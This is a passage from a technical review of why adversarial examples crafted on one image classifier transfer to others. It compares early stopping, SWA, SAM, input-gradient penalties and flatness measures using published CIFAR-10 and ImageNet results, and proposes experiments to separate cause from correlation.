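Unstable training prevented the most useful experiment, which would follow a surrogate trained only on non-robust features from epoch to epoch. The experiment still looks feasible, because the ResNet-18 with batch normalization that Benz and colleagues trained on $D_{rand}$ did learn after a slow start. A lower initial learning rate or a warm-up might stabilize a ResNet-50. The learning rate would have to drop only after the network had learned the task, and the perturbations in the training set should come from a network unrelated to any of the targets.

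If this surrogate's success against ordinary targets kept rising after the drop, the original feature explanation would regain much of its plausibility. If its success peaked and fell as usual, robust features could not be necessary for the peak, because the surrogate would have almost none.

A peak would not rule out the version based on degrees of fragility. To test that version, researchers could measure how much of the surrogate's accuracy survives direct attacks at each checkpoint, using budgets such as 0.1/255, 0.25/255 and 0.5/255. They could also replace the success rate with the direct comparison of representations that Springer and colleagues used. If very fragile features cause the decline, accuracy at the smallest budgets should start to fall at the same epoch as transfer, and the two should still fall together when researchers move the learning-rate drop.

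## Does flatness cause better transfer or only accompany it?

On CIFAR-10, sharpness and transfer moved in opposite directions, but other properties of the network changed at the same time. A better test is to make surrogates flat on purpose and see whether they transfer better. Gubri and colleagues did this with seven training methods, and all seven produced better surrogates than ordinary full training. Something about training for flatness clearly helps, but it is harder to establish whether the flatness itself is responsible and whether early stopping works for the same reason.

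### Two ways to flatten a surrogate

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several late epochs of an ordinary training run. Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the last quarter of each run, then recomputed the batch normalization statistics because the averaged network's activations differ from those of the networks that were averaged.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes every training step. It first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Leaving out weight decay, one step is

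$$v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\lVert \nabla_w L(w) \rVert_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w+v)$$

Each step needs two gradients, so SAM takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

A loss valley with one weight shows the effect. If the learning rate is 0.01, the radius $\rho$ is 0.3 and the weight starts at 0.1, SAM uses the slope at 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Narrow valley, curvature 50 | Wide valley, curvature 2 |
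|---|---|---|
| Slope at 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Slope at 0.4 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Weight after an ordinary step | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| Weight after a SAM step | −0.1 | 0.092 |

In the narrow valley, the next SAM step takes the weight from −0.1 back to 0.1, so it never settles. In the wide valley, the weight keeps moving down until it is within about 0.003 of the floor. SAM therefore keeps the weights out of narrow minima that they could otherwise enter at a learning rate of 0.01.

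Gubri and colleagues compared the methods at a budget of 4/255, averaging over ten targets on each dataset.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 56.6% | 13.3% |
| SWA | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| Best epoch of ordinary training | 67.7% | 14.5% |
| SAM, $\rho$ = 0.05 | 77.3% | 18.7% |

The SAM radius is usually set to 0.05 to improve accuracy. A much larger radius worked better for transfer, reported as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, large-radius SAM reached 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet.

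Higher accuracy can't explain these gains. On CIFAR-10, the large-radius surrogate classified 94.6% of test images correctly, compared with 94.5% for the ordinarily trained network. On ImageNet, it was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 74.5% compared with 75.7%.

The result most relevant to early stopping comes from Gubri and colleagues, who report that a surrogate trained with large-radius SAM transfers best at the end of training, with no late decline. The learning-rate schedule was the same as before, so a low learning rate does not necessarily make a surrogate worse.

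### Why averaging helps less than stopping early

SAM moves the weights to a different part of the loss surface than ordinary training does, so its success shows that better regions exist, but not that an early checkpoint is a good surrogate because it lies in one. SWA is closer to early stopping because it also uses weights from an ordinary training run.

On CIFAR-10, SWA closed 3.9 percentage points of the 11.1-point gap between the fully trained network and the best epoch. On ImageNet, it slightly outperformed the best epoch. If averaging made the CIFAR-10 network flatter than the early checkpoint, flatness can't be the whole explanation, because the early checkpoint was still the better surrogate by about 7 points. But Gubri and colleagues give sharpness curves only for the ordinary training run, so we don't know how flat the averaged network was.

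SWA may also have changed the network very little. The learning rate was 0.001 throughout the last quarter of both runs, so the weights barely moved between epochs and their mean would be close to the final network. The LGV copies come from further training at a rate of 0.05, and their average covers a much wider region. On ImageNet at 4/255, adversarial examples made on the averaged LGV network fooled the ten targets 38.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.8% for plain SWA and 20.0% for the early checkpoint. This is better evidence than the SWA result that flatness causes better transfer, although the extra training at a high rate may also have changed what the network computes.

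Slight adversarial training (SAT), which also tends to make a network flatter, complicates the picture. On average, it did 23 points worse than large-radius SAM on CIFAR-10 but about 1 point better on ImageNet, where the two differed widely against individual targets:

| ImageNet target, 4/255 | Large-radius SAM | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | 58.2% | 48.1% |
| Inception v3 | 20.5% | 40.8% |
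| ViT-B | 4.0% | 17.4% |

SAM did better against targets similar to the surrogate, and SAT did better against more distant ones. If the two methods differed only in how much flatness they produced, their ranking would not reverse. SAT must also change something else that matters for distant targets, and robust features are an obvious candidate.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

Sharpness depends on both the function a network computes and how its weights represent that function. Suppose a batch normalization layer follows a layer of filters. Doubling every filter weight doubles the activations, but also doubles the standard deviation that batch normalization divides by, so the output stays the same. A change to the weights now has to be twice as large to have the same effect, so the curvature along those weights falls to a quarter of its original value.

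The two networks give identical outputs and identical image gradients, so an attack on either produces the same adversarial examples, even though one network is four times as sharp along those weights. Sharpness in the weights therefore can't cause poor transfer by itself. It can matter only if it comes with a difference in the function the network computes.

This also affects the sharpness curves. With the settings of the CIFAR-10 run (a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005), weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 62% over 50 epochs. In layers followed by BN, that would make the curvature about seven times higher without changing any predictions. Gradient updates also make the weights larger, so the true effect is smaller, but shrinking weights could explain some of the slow rise in sharpness late in training.

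ASAM, a variant of SAM, reduces this problem by adjusting its search region to the scale of the weights. Combined with another variant, it gave the best surrogate in the main comparison on both datasets, with 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% on ImageNet. Flatness adjusted for scale thus predicts transfer at least as well as ordinary flatness.

### Stronger weight decay does not help

SAM may work simply because it keeps the network from fitting its training data closely, in which case any other strong regularization should also help. Gubri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 for ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, using seven values of weight decay from 0.000005 to 0.005.

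The best weight decay for the two deeper surrogates was 0.0005, the same value used to train the targets. Adversarial examples from ResNet-18 transferred better with weaker weight decay. Gubri and colleagues suggest that this lets the smaller network approximate the larger targets' complicated functions more closely.

This counts against the rule that a more regularized surrogate transfers better, which Demontis and colleagues had found in small networks. It is weaker evidence against the simplicity explanation as a whole, because smaller weights don't make the function simpler where BN follows a layer. Weight decay may therefore have a different effect here than it did in a network with two hidden layers. The test also used only one surrogate for each setting, and its outcome could also mean that a surrogate does best when its training recipe matches the target's.

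Matching can't fully explain transfer, though. The targets were trained without SAM, yet adversarial examples from a SAM surrogate fooled them more often than examples from a surrogate trained exactly as the targets were.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* offers a different account, in which transfer depends on two properties of the surrogate's loss as a function of the image. The first is smoothness. For each image, take the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values, and average over the data:

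$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{max}\left(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\right)\right]$$

A low $\sigma$ means the surrogate is smooth, so its gradient changes little as the attack perturbs the image. The second property, gradient similarity ($S$), is the gradient alignment that Miller and Vosoughi measured.

The paper proves a lower limit on the probability that an adversarial example fools both networks. When the attack nearly always succeeds on the surrogate, the limit has the form

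$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \geq C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{min}}$$

where $S_{min}$ is the lowest similarity on any image and $k$ is positive. $C$ is larger for a smoother surrogate and smaller when either network is inaccurate. The limit therefore rises with both smoothness and similarity. Because it depends on the worst image in the whole distribution, it is a guide to the direction of each effect and not to its size.

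Some training methods trade smoothness against gradient similarity. Adversarial training, for example, makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Very small training perturbations improve smoothness quickly and reduce similarity only a little, so transfer improves. Larger ones add little further smoothness but keep reducing similarity. The paper attributes the loss of similarity to a shift in the training data, since adversarial images differ from the ones the target learned from.

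Its experiments with other training methods separate the two properties further. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of at most 4/255. Label smoothing trains the network to give every wrong class a small probability. The two input penalties penalize large gradients with respect to the image, one for the loss and the other for the network's outputs.

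| Surrogate training | Smoothness | Gradient similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | 0.141 | 42.3% |
| Label smoothing | Better | 0.047 | 28.6% |
| Input penalty on the loss | Much better | 0.139 | 55.6% |
| Input penalty on the outputs | Much better | 0.185 | 65.8% |
| SAM | Better | 0.196 | 64.3% |

The penalty on the loss made the surrogate much smoother but barely changed its similarity to the target, and transfer success rose by 13 points. Smoothness seems to help on its own here, although the same surrogate did 7 points worse than the ordinary one against DenseNet-121. Label smoothing also made the surrogate smoother, but it made it much less similar to the target, and transfer fell.

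SAM had the highest similarity in the table but only a moderate gain in smoothness, so its success doesn't clearly show that flat weights help by making the loss smoother around the image. Much of the benefit may come from gradients that point in a more widely shared direction. The paper suggests that a SAM network behaves a little like an average over many possible networks, but calls this "merely intuitive and speculative".

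Combining SAM with the penalty on the outputs raised similarity to 0.219 and success to 70.1%, better than either method alone. SAM no longer beat the input penalties on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the same budget, its average success over four targets was 20%, compared with 23% and 26% for the two penalties and 11% for ordinary training.

### What this account implies for early checkpoints

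Across all CIFAR-10 and ImageNette surrogates, smoothness and similarity together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and the budget. On CIFAR-10, their relative importance changed with the budget. For DenseNet-121, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.42 at 4/255 to 0.70 at 16/255, while the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59. This makes sense because success depends almost entirely on the starting direction when the image can move only a short way, but on how quickly the gradient turns when the path is longer.

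These surrogates were all fully trained, so the study does not test early stopping directly. But its distinction fits what the checkpoint studies found. The early checkpoint had a larger advantage at 4/255 than at 2/255, which suggests that its main strength is smoothness. Miller and Vosoughi's measurements suggest the same, because late training raised curvature but hardly lowered alignment in many pairs.

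If so, early stopping and SAM both avoid a loss of smoothness, but SAM also brings the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's. That would explain why SAM beats the best epoch of ordinary training so clearly.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* includes one experiment that comes close to switching SAM off. It took finished CIFAR-10 surrogates trained with SAM, trained them further at a constant learning rate of 0.05, and attacked the copies saved along the way. When the further training also used SAM, average success over four targets at 4/255 rose from 76% to 81%. When it used ordinary SGD, success fell to 70%, although attacking many copies usually helps. Evidently the network stays a good surrogate only if something keeps it in the region SAM found, and a high learning rate was not enough to do so. This result fits poorly with the view that a high rate alone keeps the weights out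 of harmful regions.

The same paper includes a rare test with transformer surrogates. With perturbations of up to 16/255, adversarial examples from two ViT networks trained with SAM fooled all six targets more often than those from the standard versions. For ViT-B/16, the average success rate rose from 39% to 61%. The standard versions had also been pre-trained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with heavily altered images, so SAM was not the only difference.

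### Changing the target's flatness

An experiment can also vary the target and keep the surrogates fixed. Zimmer and Karame (2025) did this in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* to study a defence. They trained CIFAR-10 targets with different learning rates and attacked each with examples made on ten surrogates with standard settings, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lower learning rates tend to lead to sharper minima, and Zimmer and Karame expected sharper targets to be harder to fool by transfer.

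| Target's starting learning rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% |

The figures are for a single ResNet-18. The largest reported improvement was for three networks, each trained on a different third of the data and combined by voting. Their combined accuracy under attack rose from 2% at the highest rates to 66% at a rate of 0.001.

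The sharper target produced by a low learning rate was harder to fool with other networks' examples but easier to fool directly. When the attacker could send 500 queries, the single network's accuracy under attack fell from 26% at a learning rate of 0.1 to 13% at 0.0001.

Zimmer and Karame support their expectation with an upper limit on transfer. The target's part of it is

$$\frac{\xi}{m - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S_{max}}{2}}\right) - \sigma_{max}\,\epsilon^2}$$

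where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $m$ its lowest loss on any wrong label, $B$ the largest length of its gradient, $S_{max}$ the highest gradient similarity with the surrogate, and $\sigma_{max}$ the target's largest curvature with respect to the image. They conclude that the limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. But a larger $\sigma_{max}$ makes the denominator smaller, which raises the limit. The conclusion holds only if similarity falls far enough to outweigh this, and they do find that it falls as the target gets sharper.

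So the results may reflect similarity between surrogate and target more than sharpness. A target trained with an unusual learning rate learns a function unlike those of the ten surrogates trained with standard settings, and their adversarial examples transfer badly to it. Attacking the low-rate targets from surrogates trained at the same low rate would test this. The mismatch would be responsible if attack success recovered, and sharpness itself would be the better explanation if it stayed low.

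### Flatness around the adversarial image

In research on transfer attacks, "flatness" can also describe the loss around an adversarial image. The weights stay fixed, and the attack searches for an adversarial image whose neighbours also have a high loss. The surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis connects the two meanings by assuming that when a network's loss is flat around its weights, the loss also has wide peaks around its images.

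Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two versions of flatness around an image. Let $J_{adv}$ be the loss that the attack tries to lower, which is the negative of the usual loss. Within a radius $\xi$ of the adversarial image $x_{adv}$, they define

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'}\left[J_{adv}(x') - J_{adv}(x_{adv})\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x'} \lVert \nabla J_{adv}(x') \rVert_2$$

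$\Psi_0$ is the most the attack could lose by moving to a neighbouring image, and $\Psi_1$ depends on the steepest slope nearby. Relying on either alone can be misleading, because an attack may find a small flat patch with steep slopes just outside it, which Zhang and colleagues call "deceptive flatness". Their attack lowers a weighted sum of $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$, and they report that it transfers better on ImageNet images than six earlier attacks.

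Attacks that search for wide peaks in the loss can help test why SAM surrogates are better. If wider peaks were the only reason, such an attack should reduce SAM's advantage, because it could find wide peaks on an ordinary surrogate too. Gubri and colleagues ran one such attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), from ordinary and SAM-trained ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet.

| Attack, 4/255 | Ordinary surrogate | Large-radius SAM | Difference |
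|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 17.8% | 48.8% | 31 points |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% | 30 points |
| LGV | 53.5% | 54.7% | 1 point |

RAP improved both surrogates by about 8 points and left SAM's advantage almost intact. Flatness around the image and flatness around the weights therefore seem to help transfer in largely different ways. SAM's advantage disappeared only with LGV, which moves the weights. This may be partly because LGV's further training with ordinary SGD undoes SAM's effect.

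This weakens the misalignment hypothesis's claim that flat weights lead to wide peaks, at least as an explanation of SAM. It leaves open whether wide peaks explain the success of early checkpoints. Nobody seems to have run RAP or the newer attack from both an early and a late checkpoint of the same network.

### Experiments that would separate cause from correlation

The most direct test would continue training two copies of an early checkpoint, epoch 54 of the CIFAR-10 run, one with ordinary SGD and the other with SAM, using the same low learning rate and the same batches. Transfer should fall in the SGD copy. If it held steady in the SAM copy, the result would link the late decline to sharpening much more closely than a comparison between separate runs can. The reverse experiment would continue training the fully trained network with SAM at the low rate to see whether flattening it restores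 transfer.

Both experiments would need to measure sharpness (adjusted for the scale of the weights), image-space smoothness and gradient similarity at every epoch. SAM can change all three, so a steady success rate would not show which of them mattered.

A third copy could continue from epoch 54 with a penalty on large image gradients instead of SAM. This would keep the loss smooth around the images without directly encouraging flat weights. If transfer held steady while the weights became as sharp as in the ordinary run, smoothness would be the cause, and flat weights would be only one way to get it.
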